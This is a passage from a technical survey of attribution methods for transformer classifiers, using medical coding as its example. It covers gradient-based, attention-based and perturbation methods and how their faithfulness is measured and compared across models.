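score_i = (X_i − B_i) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂f_j(B + α(X − B))/∂X_i dα

In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores of all features always add up to f(X) − f(B), a property they call completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

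Sundararajan and colleagues also show that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its family to satisfy a certain set of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the family of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also leave room for disagreement about how to divide credit. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the features could be switched on, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. With text, points between a baseline and a word embedding also usually correspond to no word, so we may learn little from the model's gradients there about how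 it treats real text.

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but needs only one backward pass. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced the method, which replaces gradients with differences from the baseline. It calculates how far each neuron's activation is from its value on the baseline, and passes that difference back to the neuron's inputs. Under one of its rules, Rescale, the multiplier at a nonlinear step is the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains.

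In the ReLU example, the input to ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as with Integrated Gradients. The contributions again add up to the change in the output, a property that *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) calls summation-to-delta.

DeepLIFT's drawback is that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues explain that this happens because the chain rule holds for gradients but generally not for ratios of finite differences. They note that training can arrive at different internal solutions depending on the starting point. A difference in DeepLIFT scores between two training methods could therefore come from internal details that never affect a prediction. Plain gradients and Integrated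 Gradients avoid this problem, but attention weights do not, since two models can agree on every output and still attend to different positions.

### AttInGrad

Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and input times gradient often disagreed about the most important tokens and that their errors rarely overlapped. AttInGrad multiplies them:

score_i = A_ji · ‖X_i ⊙ ∂f_j/∂X_i‖₂

With invented gradient scores, the example becomes:

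| Token | Attention | Input times gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| hypertension | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| patient | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The bracket no longer ranks first because the output is hardly sensitive to its embedding, and "patient" still scores low because the code barely attends to its position. In medical coding, AttInGrad matched human evidence better than the other six methods.

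Edin and colleagues present AttInGrad as a simple way to include the influence of neighboring tokens after rollout had failed. But the product includes that influence only through the gradient, because the attention weight still belongs to the token's own position. Suppose the encoder moves nearly everything to the bracket, and the attention weights are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. With the same gradient scores, the products are 0.090, 0.012 and 0.024, so the bracket ranks first again and "hypertension" ranks last. AttInGrad works when the important word keeps a fair share of the attention, but it can't correct an explanation when that word has lost nearly all of it.

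AttInGrad also has no derivation like that of Integrated Gradients, so the case for it is empirical. The gradient already includes the effect of the final attention layer, so multiplying by the attention weight counts that layer twice, and the products do not sum to a meaningful quantity.

### Attention self-repair

Gradients can also miss important tokens because of the softmax, a problem that Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They distinguish attention scores, which are the softmax's inputs, from attention weights, which are its outputs.

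Suppose two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, while a third has a weight of practically 0 and a value of 0. The attention output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Removing the first position's attention score makes the softmax shift its weight to the second, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second also leaves the output at 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

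The gradient behaves like the single removals. Let z be the model's output, a_j an attention score, s_j the resulting weight and g_j = ∂z/∂s_j. Then:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_{k≠j} s_k · (g_j − g_k)

For the first position this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Raising its attention score takes weight from an equally useful position, so the gain and the loss cancel. Edin, Christensen and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad with two soldiers. Stopping only one of the two soldiers does not save the prisoner, so both seem innocent.

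The gradient is zero through the attention scores, and therefore through the model's queries and keys. A token still affects the output directly through its value vector, so its input gradient need not be zero. The method underrates tokens to the extent that they matter by attracting attention to themselves or to other positions. Discharge summaries often repeat a diagnosis, so self-repair is likely to occur in them. In language models, Edin, Christensen and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 occurrences per input, depending on the model and dataset.

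### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Their remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's prediction unchanged and makes three corrections to the backward calculation.

GIM counters self-repair by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient on the first attention score is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098. At GIM's temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the gradient rises to about 0.042, ignoring a constant factor shared by all scores. The third position, whose value differs, now has enough weight to prevent the cancellation.

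GIM's second correction treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant. Layer normalization divides each vector by a measure of its spread. Removing one component usually reduces the spread, so the division enlarges the remaining components and masks part of the removal's effect.

The third correction prevents double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In an example from Edin, Christensen and colleagues, the input is 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180, but input times gradient gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360. GIM halves the gradient at such points.

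GIM was tested on seven language models and six datasets, covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. One measure was comprehensiveness, the average percentage drop in the output as the highest-scored tokens are removed, expressed as a fraction. For the smallest Llama model on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for input times gradient, 0.20 for Integrated Gradients, 0.26 for DeepLIFT and 0.69 for GIM. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also adjusts the backward pass, reached 0.66. GIM scored best in most combinations of model and dataset, but AttnLRP was close behind and sometimes ahead.

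Most of the improvement seems to come from the other two corrections. In the same test, comprehensiveness fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the correction for layer normalization and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the softmax correction. Removing the softmax correction raised comprehensiveness from 0.51 to 0.62 for one Qwen model on a fact-checking dataset, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.50 for a larger Qwen model on hate speech. Self-repair is real, but these results give limited support to the idea that it is the main reason gradient explanations fail.

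Whether to correct for it also depends on what the scores are used for. If a coder deletes one of two mentions of hypertension, the other still justifies the code, so low scores for both correctly predict that deleting either one alone will change nothing. Both mentions deserve high scores if the coder wants to find the evidence. Edin, Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that GIM simply assumes that a change to the input affects all the interacting attention scores together.

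### Baseline, sign and output

Two testers can use the same gradient method on the same model and get different rankings because the method's name does not specify several choices.

One choice in computing gradient-based scores is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding for text and recommend checking that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero. Edin and colleagues use a start token, a row of mask tokens and an end token, while Edin, Christensen and colleagues use the embedding of a space. Input times gradient has an implicit baseline of zero. Using mask tokens requires care when comparing training methods, because the model trained with token masking has had more exposure to them than the others.

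A tester also has to reduce the hundreds of numbers for each token to one. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and multiplying them by the gradient gave +0.4 and −0.4 for one token and +0.2 and +0.1 for another. The signed sums are 0 and 0.3, which ranks the second token higher, but the L2 norms are about 0.57 and 0.22, which ranks the first higher. The L2 norm also drops the sign. In "no history of hypertension", the word "no" should lower the probability of I10 if the model understands negation. A signed sum can show this as a negative score, but the L2 norm makes "no" look like evidence for the code. Taking the L2 norm of Integrated Gradients, as Edin and colleagues do, also loses completeness, because the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. GIM uses a signed sum. Modarressi and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which no way of reducing the numbers was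 consistently better than the others.

The last choice is whether to take the gradient of the logit or the probability. The gradient of the probability p equals the gradient of the logit times p · (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.056 when p is 0.94. For input times gradient, this factor is the same for every token, so it does not change the token ranking for a single code. It matters if the tester uses one threshold to highlight tokens for all codes, because confident predictions will have smaller scores unless the tester rescales them. With Integrated Gradients, the factor changes along the path from the baseline, so the ranking can change too. Edin and colleagues define f as the probability, while GIM uses the logit.

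### The cost of LIME and KernelSHAP

One can also score words without gradients or attention by removing them and observing how the model's output changes. The simplest such method, Occlusion@1, removes one token at a time. It needs a separate model run for every token, about 2,000 for an average summary, and it underrates repeated evidence for the same reason that single removals do in the self-repair example.

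LIME hides random sets of tokens, records the output each time and fits a linear model to the results, using its coefficients as the scores. KernelSHAP uses a weighted version of this regression to approximate Shapley values, which average a token's contribution over all possible combinations of the other tokens. Both methods estimate one coefficient per token, so a long record needs many masked copies, and each copy requires running the model on the whole record.

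Edin and colleagues report that these methods take about 45 minutes per document on an A100 GPU. At that rate, explaining the 61 test summaries for all fifty models would take nearly 2,300 hours, two and a half times as long as training the models. The team therefore tried the methods on only one model with standard training and left them out of the main comparison. The methods are much faster on short texts such as single sentences.

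### Following each token through the network

DecompX takes up the idea behind rollout but keeps whole vectors instead of single numbers. At every layer, Modarressi and colleagues write the vector at position i as a sum of parts, one for each input token k:

x_i = Σ_k x_{i←k}

DecompX passes each token's part of the representation through the attention, normalization and feed-forward steps, and then through the classifier. Because the feed-forward activation function is nonlinear, DecompX replaces it with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output for the current input, and applies the same slope to every part. It also divides the network's bias terms among the tokens. The final parts add up to the logit of the chosen class, so each token gets a positive or negative score without an L2 norm.

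On a sentiment dataset, masking the tokens that DecompX ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.340 for Integrated Gradients and 0.310 for input times gradient. Part of this lead may come from DecompX's use of signed scores. Modarressi and colleagues used L2 norms for the gradient methods, so those scores could not separate words that supported the prediction from words that opposed it. When they left the classifier out of DecompX and used a norm instead, its performance dropped sharply.

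Edin and colleagues mention DecompX as a promising candidate for medical coding. DecompX stores a separate vector for every pair of tokens. For a whole record of 2,000 tokens, with 768 numbers per vector, that would be about 3 billion numbers per layer. PLM-CA splits the record into segments of 128 tokens, which reduces this to about 13 million per segment. One would still have to extend DecompX to the attention layer that gives each code its own weights.

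### Learning scores from attention patterns

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to convert attention into scores. The classifier, BERT, is a pre-trained transformer that predicts from a summary token at the start of the text. For each word token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from BERT's last layer. These are the attention from the summary token to the word, and from the word to the summary token, in each of 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns them into a probability that the token is important. The training targets are words marked by people or, for two of the three datasets, by a language model.

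Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third. Its F1 score against human markings was 0.398 for sentiment, 0.468 for grammatical errors and 0.473 for hate speech, higher than any established method in the comparison. The grammar result is weaker than it looks, because random marking scored 0.387 on that task, ahead of all twelve established methods, and the lower end of ExpNet's 95% confidence interval is 0.389.

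These scores measure agreement with people, and Mihaila did not test faithfulness. Mihaila considers agreement the more principled measure for high-stakes uses, partly because removing words creates unnatural text. But ExpNet learns to find the words that people would mark, whether or not BERT relied on them, and its training examples include only correct predictions. A scorer trained this way could therefore fail in cases like the heart-failure patient on lisinopril.

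## Measuring faithfulness within one model

The scores of the seven attribution methods can't be checked against correct scores, because knowing which words the model used would require a perfect attribution method. The usual test is therefore to change the input and measure the effect on the output. If an explanation for I10 ranks "HTN" first, masking "HTN" should lower the output for I10, and masking the lowest-ranked words should not.

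### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with evidence marked by people, used two measures based on this idea. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency scores are also good, despite the name, because the score is near zero when the highlighted words are enough for the prediction.

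These formulas apply to a set of words, but an attribution method scores every word. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in the dataset, or calculate the drop for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

For medical coding, Edin and colleagues mask one token after another, divide each drop by the original output and count negative drops as zero:

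comprehensiveness = (1/K) · Σ_{i=1…K} max(0, f(X) − f(X with the top i masked)) / f(X)

sufficiency = (1/K) · Σ_{i=1…K} max(0, f(X) − f(X with all but the top i masked)) / f(X)

They set K to 100. Their sufficiency formula also includes a step with every token masked, which adds at most 0.01 and is left out here.

Suppose K is only 2, the model gives I10 a probability of 0.8 for some note, and the explanation ranks "HTN" first and "lisinopril" second:

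| Change to the note | Output | Drop | Drop divided by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask "HTN" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Mask "HTN" and "lisinopril" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| Keep only "HTN" and "lisinopril" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Keep only "HTN" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.375 |

Comprehensiveness is the average of 0.625 and 0.875, or 0.75. Sufficiency is the average of 0.125 and 0.375, or 0.25.

The division puts all codes on the same scale. Without it, a code with an output of 0.5 could score at most 0.5 on comprehensiveness, however good its explanation.

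The medical coding version counts negative drops as zero, which hides cases where the output rose after the highlighted words were removed. In DeYoung and colleagues' original version, these cases appear as negative values, which are a warning sign. Counting them as zero also keeps small rises and falls from canceling out. For example, relative drops of 0.02 and −0.02 average to 0 in the original version but to 0.01 in the medical coding version.

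Edin and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens because going through the whole record brought comprehensiveness close to one and sufficiency close to zero, which made differences hard to see. Suppose masking tokens in the order of one ranking brings the output to zero after 20 tokens, while another ranking takes 60. Their comprehensiveness scores are 0.99 and 0.97 when averaged over all 2,000 tokens of a typical summary, but 0.80 and 0.40 when averaged over the first 100. Stopping early also saves time, since every step requires another run of the model.

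### Two ways for a ranking to be wrong

Comprehensiveness is low when unimportant words rank high, because masking the top-ranked words then hides words that the prediction did not depend on. Sufficiency is high when important words rank low, because the few words kept do not include them. Edin and colleagues treat the first ranking error as a false positive and the second as a false negative.

A ranking can do very well on one measure and badly on the other, depending on how the model combines words. Suppose a model suggests the code for a personal history of nicotine dependence only if the text contains both "history" and "smoking". Its output is 0.9 with both words and 0.1 otherwise. An explanation ranks "smoking" first and "history" five-hundredth. Masking "smoking" lowers the output to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.89, the best possible score. But the sufficiency test keeps at most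 the top 100 words, which don't include "history", so the output is 0.1 at every step. Sufficiency is therefore also 0.89, which is a very poor score because lower sufficiency is better.

Repeated evidence has the opposite effect. If a record mentions hypertension five times and any one mention is enough for the model to output 0.9, a ranking that puts one mention at the top and the other four near the bottom has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, because removing the top-ranked words always leaves four mentions.

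Gradients can therefore score better on one measure and attention on the other. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against source texts, DeYoung and colleagues found that gradients did slightly better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better (0.059 against 0.037 for attention), and slightly worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.136 against 0.122).

### Why every table needs a random ranking

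Neither measure has a fixed value that counts as good, because the scores depend on how the model reacts to losing any words at all. For the standard medical coding model, Edin and colleagues report that ranking tokens at random gives a comprehensiveness of 0.03 and a sufficiency of 0.92. Up to 100 tokens picked at random from a long record rarely include the few that matter, whether the picked tokens are masked or kept. This leaves a lot of room for an attribution method to do better.

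In other tasks, attention has almost no advantage over random rankings. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues measured a sufficiency of 0.022 for attention and an average of 0.005 for random rankings (lower is better). The model's F1 score was only 0.47, so it had probably learned little from the passages, and its output hardly changed whichever words remained. On e-SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs, attention beat the random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but lost on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). Without the random rankings, the BoolQ score would look excellent, and neither result would show that attention was worse than chance at finding words that suffice.

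### The problem of unnatural inputs

Both measures assume that the output falls because the model has lost information. But it could fall simply because the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The classifier learned from whole discharge summaries, not from summaries in which 1,900 of 2,000 tokens are mask tokens.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) calls for a more careful version of the objection. For one trained model, the paper argues, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, while the model's output on masked text depends partly on its random starting weights and training settings.

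Their example is a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment training data. Suppose two models trained with different seeds both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other gives it 0.30. Masking "superb" then lowers the probability by 0.05 in the first model and by 0.65 in the second, although both may have learned the same thing about the word.

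Hase and colleagues also tested how much it matters how words are removed. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten seeds each on sentence pairs and on movie-review sentiment, then removed the same random words in five ways: replacing them with mask tokens, replacing their embeddings with zeros, deleting them, blocking attention to them, or averaging the predictions over likely substitutes. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. Zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on sentiment by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did. Because the same words were removed each time, the extra loss must have come from what replaced them.

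Medical coding therefore uses one of the two better options, mask tokens, but the problem is probably much worse for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. Pre-training usually masks 12% or 15% of the tokens for models like RoBERTa. Masking 100 tokens of an average summary to measure comprehensiveness hides 5% of it, while keeping only 100 to measure sufficiency hides 95%. Fine-tuning on unmasked text may also make the model forget how to handle masks, so even masking 5% carries some risk.

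### Replacing words with fluent text

One remedy is to replace the important words with other words that fit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, train language models as editors to do this. They mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and the editor fills the gaps with text meant to change the predicted label. If the label stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. The more faithful the attribution method, the fewer words the editor should need to change.

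They tested a small language model, Gemma-2b, in two versions, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained only to follow general instructions. They counted an edited text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of 200 original sentences. On movie-review sentiment, the rates were:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
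| Fluent text from an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Mask tokens | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

The ranges cover three attribution methods and, where applicable, three editors. For the instruction-tuned model, the editors clearly solve a problem. Different editors also gave similar rankings of the attribution methods, while the cruder replacements gave differing ones. For the fine-tuned model, all replacements gave similar rankings.

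Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to odd text, so a rate near zero in the fine-tuned model's column may reflect that lower sensitivity rather than sensible predictions on such text. The column may therefore be less reassuring than it looks for medical coding, which also uses a fine-tuned classifier. The BERT and RoBERTa models that reacted so differently to zeros and mask tokens were fine-tuned too.

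Fluent replacements also add information. Changing "history of hypertension" to "history of asthma" removes the evidence for I10, but changing it to "no hypertension" also adds evidence against it, and the test can't separate the two effects. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that editors may exploit the model's shortcuts, and that editing long texts is resource-intensive. In a discharge summary, an editor might have to rewrite every mention of a disease without contradicting the rest of the record.

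### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to train a model on the altered texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked features from the training and test data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. If the features mattered, the new model should be less accurate than one trained after random removal.

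When a text repeats information, removing words may not lower accuracy until every copy is gone. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore removed words in rounds, recalculating the importance scores with a retrained model each time. Across eight datasets and two types of model, they found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

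A worse problem with ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the explanation, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. The new model may learn to use words that the old one ignored. Removing words can also leak the label. If the explanations lead to mostly adjectives being removed from positive reviews and mostly verbs from negative ones, the new model can predict the label from which kind of word is missing. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test is persistently biased towards blurry attributions.

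In medical coding, retraining would take prohibitively long. Testing seven attribution methods at five levels of removal, with five repeats each, would take 175 training runs, or 1,400 hours at eight hours per run. Each code also has its own explanation, so removing the evidence for I10 from a record produces a different text from removing the evidence for pneumonia, and the two codes would need separate retrained models.

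### Models that accept masks

Retraining is unnecessary if the original model can handle masked text. Hase and colleagues train for this by adding a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Madsen and colleagues leave half of each training batch intact and mask the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. They also test statistically whether the model's internal activations on masked test texts match those on randomly masked validation texts. This test can detect a mismatch but cannot rule one out.

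The training of Hase and colleagues cost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average and made accuracy on texts with missing words up to 22.9 points higher. It also changed the faithfulness scores, shown here in percentage points for two attribution methods:

| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, model used to missing words |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
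| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs), LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, Integrated Gradients | 34.0 | 43.2 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs can heavily influence the scores. Their results are less worrying for ranking attribution methods on one model. LIME beat Integrated Gradients on both measures, on all five datasets in their main comparison, with or without the extra training. On SNLI, however, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for the ordinary model but worse sufficiency for the model with the extra training. Large differences between methods are therefore fairly trustworthy, but small differences and absolute values are not. This matters even more when comparing differently trained models.

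Training with masks is the best of the three remedies for anyone building a new classifier. It can't validate an explanation of an existing classifier, because the extra training changes the model. It may also favor attribution methods based on masking words, because the faithfulness test masks words too. Madsen and colleagues found that these methods generally scored better than gradients.

### Adversarial sensitivity

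Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose testing explanations by finding a small edit that changes the model's prediction, rather than by erasing words. The edit might introduce a synonym, a misspelling, or a different name or number. They argue that if the prediction changes, the model's reasoning must have changed too, so a faithful explanation should look different. They keep only edited texts whose new prediction has a probability above 70%, partly to avoid out-of-distribution inputs.

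They measure the difference between the rankings before and after the edit as:

d = 1 − (τ + 1) / 2

Here τ is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that can handle texts with different tokens. Identical rankings give d = 0, unrelated rankings 0.5 and reversed rankings 1. A higher d counts as better. Manna and Sett describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, so failing it is evidence against a method, but passing it does not prove faithfulness.

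LIME and SHAP did well on both this test and the erasure tests. Plain gradients and input times gradient did not agree. For BERT on movie-review sentiment, the results were:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | d, synonyms | d, misspellings | d, names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Input times gradient | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

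Plain gradients scored best on both erasure measures but far below the best method on adversarial sensitivity. This reversal occurred in all six combinations of two models and three datasets.

Manna and Sett take such disagreements as a reason to adopt their test, but a flaw in the test may be causing them. A random ranking, newly drawn for each text, would score about 0.5, far better than plain gradients. Scores well above 0.5 mean that the ranking tends to reverse, which is a suspiciously large effect for changing a name or a number.

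The signs of the scores could explain it. For example, a model with two classes might score the words in a review as evidence for the positive class, with +0.5 for "great", +0.1 for "acting", −0.2 for "plot" and −0.4 for "dull". If a tiny edit elsewhere changes the prediction to negative, the explanation now concerns the negative class, so all four signs flip and the ranking reverses, although the model uses these words exactly as before. Unsigned scores would keep the same order. The test may therefore mostly separate signed from unsigned methods. On a news dataset with four classes, where the scores for two classes need not mirror each other, the values for input times gradient were mostly lower, which fits this explanation.

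If so, the L2-norm scores that Edin and colleagues use would tend to fail the test whether or not they are faithful. A fairer version would explain the same class before and after the edit. It would also compare d with its value for similar edits that leave the prediction unchanged, since an unstable method would have a high d for both. Medical coding would still require a lot of computation, because the synonym search tries up to 50 replacements per word, or up to 100,000 model runs for one code in a 2,000-word record.

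## Comparing scores between differently trained models

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can show which of several attribution methods is most faithful to one model. They are much less reliable for testing whether a change in training made a model's explanations more faithful, because the scores also depend on how the model uses its input. DeYoung and colleagues described the averaged versions of these metrics as scoring a token ordering "under a model", and an equally good ordering can get a different score under another model.

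### Two models with perfect explanations

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) use two linear models to demonstrate the problem, because their correct attributions are easy to work out. Each model has four inputs, each present or absent, and outputs the sum of the weights of those present. Model A's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and Model B's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With all four inputs present, both models output 1, and each input contributes its weight.

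Ranking the inputs by weight is therefore a perfect explanation of either model. Comprehensiveness removes inputs from the top of this ranking and sufficiency from the bottom. The total drop in the output after each removal is:

| Inputs removed | A, from the top | B, from the top | A, from the bottom | B, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
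| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Model B has better comprehensiveness (0.90 against 0.75) and better sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50, where lower is better) because it gets most of its output from one input. Both models' explanations are perfectly faithful. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues accept that it may be good for a model to rely on few inputs, but argue for measuring this separately, using entropy (here, how evenly the attribution scores are spread).

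The effect does not disappear in long records. Suppose a model's output for a code depends equally on m words, each contributing 1/m of the output, and a perfect explanation ranks those words first. The medical coding version of comprehensiveness averages over the first 100 masked tokens, so for m up to 100 the score is:

1 − (m − 1) / 200

A perfect explanation scores 1.00 if the model uses one word, 0.955 if it uses ten and 0.905 if it uses twenty. Training that reduced the number of words a model uses from twenty to ten could therefore raise the score by 0.05 without making any explanation more faithful. That is as large as the biggest difference in comprehensiveness that Edin and colleagues found between any two of their five training methods under the same attribution method.

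### How a model combines words

Scores also depend on whether a model requires just one of several words or all of them together. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues illustrate this with two more models of four inputs. The OR model outputs 0.7 if at least one of the first two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of the last two is. The AND model adds the same amounts, but only when both inputs of a pair are present.

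Weights no longer give the correct attributions, so the comparison uses the best and worst averages across all 24 removal orders. In the OR model, removing one input of a pair doesn't change the output while the other is still there, so even the best order gives drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.60. In the AND model, removing one input of each pair brings the output to zero, so the best order gives drops of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925.

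The table below gives the limits for all four models. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the average over all 24 orders, which is the expected score of a random ranking.

| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 |

The upper limit is the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lower limit is the best possible sufficiency. A comprehensiveness of 0.65 is higher than any ranking can achieve for the OR model but the worst possible score for the AND model.

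The earlier record with five interchangeable mentions of hypertension resembles the OR model, and the earlier model that needs both "history" and "smoking" resembles the AND model. If a new training method makes the classifier rely on two pieces of evidence instead of one, comprehensiveness may rise and sufficiency may get worse, even if the attribution method works as well as before.

### Normalizing by the limits

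Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for the same model and the same text:

normalized score = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The best possible comprehensiveness then becomes 1 and the best possible sufficiency becomes 0. Models A and B, with their perfect explanations, get exactly these values. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would turn the best comprehensiveness into 0. The paper's algorithm uses the version above.)

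The limits are hard to find. The exact method requires trying every order in which the words can be masked, and a 12-word text has 479,001,600 orders. The model's output depends only on which words are masked, not on the order of masking, so one could instead work with the 4,096 different masked versions of the text. But that number doubles with every additional word, which makes the exact limits impractical to compute for anything longer than a sentence or two.

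For longer texts, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues use beam search, which follows only the most promising orders. To find the upper limit with a beam of width B, it works as follows:

1. Mask each word on its own and record how far the output drops.
2. Keep the B words with the largest drops as the beginnings of B orders.
3. Extend each order by every word not yet masked, add the new drop to the order's running total, and keep the B orders with the highest totals.
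4. Repeat step 3 until every word is masked, then divide the highest total by the number of words.

A second search finds the lower limit by keeping the lowest totals. B starts at 1 and is doubled until the limits stay nearly the same twice in a row.

A narrow beam can fail when words matter only in combination. Masking any single input of the OR model changes nothing, so a search with B = 1 picks its first input at random. If that input belongs to the 0.3 pair, the search next masks the other input of the pair, because no other choice lowers the output. It ends with an upper limit of 0.40, when the true limit is 0.60. Errors of this kind always make the range look too narrow.

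### What normalization changed

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues tested twelve public models with eight attribution methods. The models were BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 classifiers, each trained on one of five datasets: Yelp reviews, two sets of movie reviews (IMDB and SST-2), news topics (AG-News) and sentence pairs (SNLI). They used up to 1,000 texts per dataset. For the exact search, they also used two small sets of texts with at most 12 words each.

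The limits differed greatly between models. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Normalization could reverse the order of two models. On short Yelp reviews, with DecompX as the attribution method, one model had a comprehensiveness of 0.51 and another had 0.61. After exact normalization, their scores were 0.84 and 0.69. Beam search with a width of 5 gave nearly the same results as the exact search, and the comprehensiveness scores for these reviews differed by at most 0.04.

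For the longer texts, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalization (1 means that nothing changed places).

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
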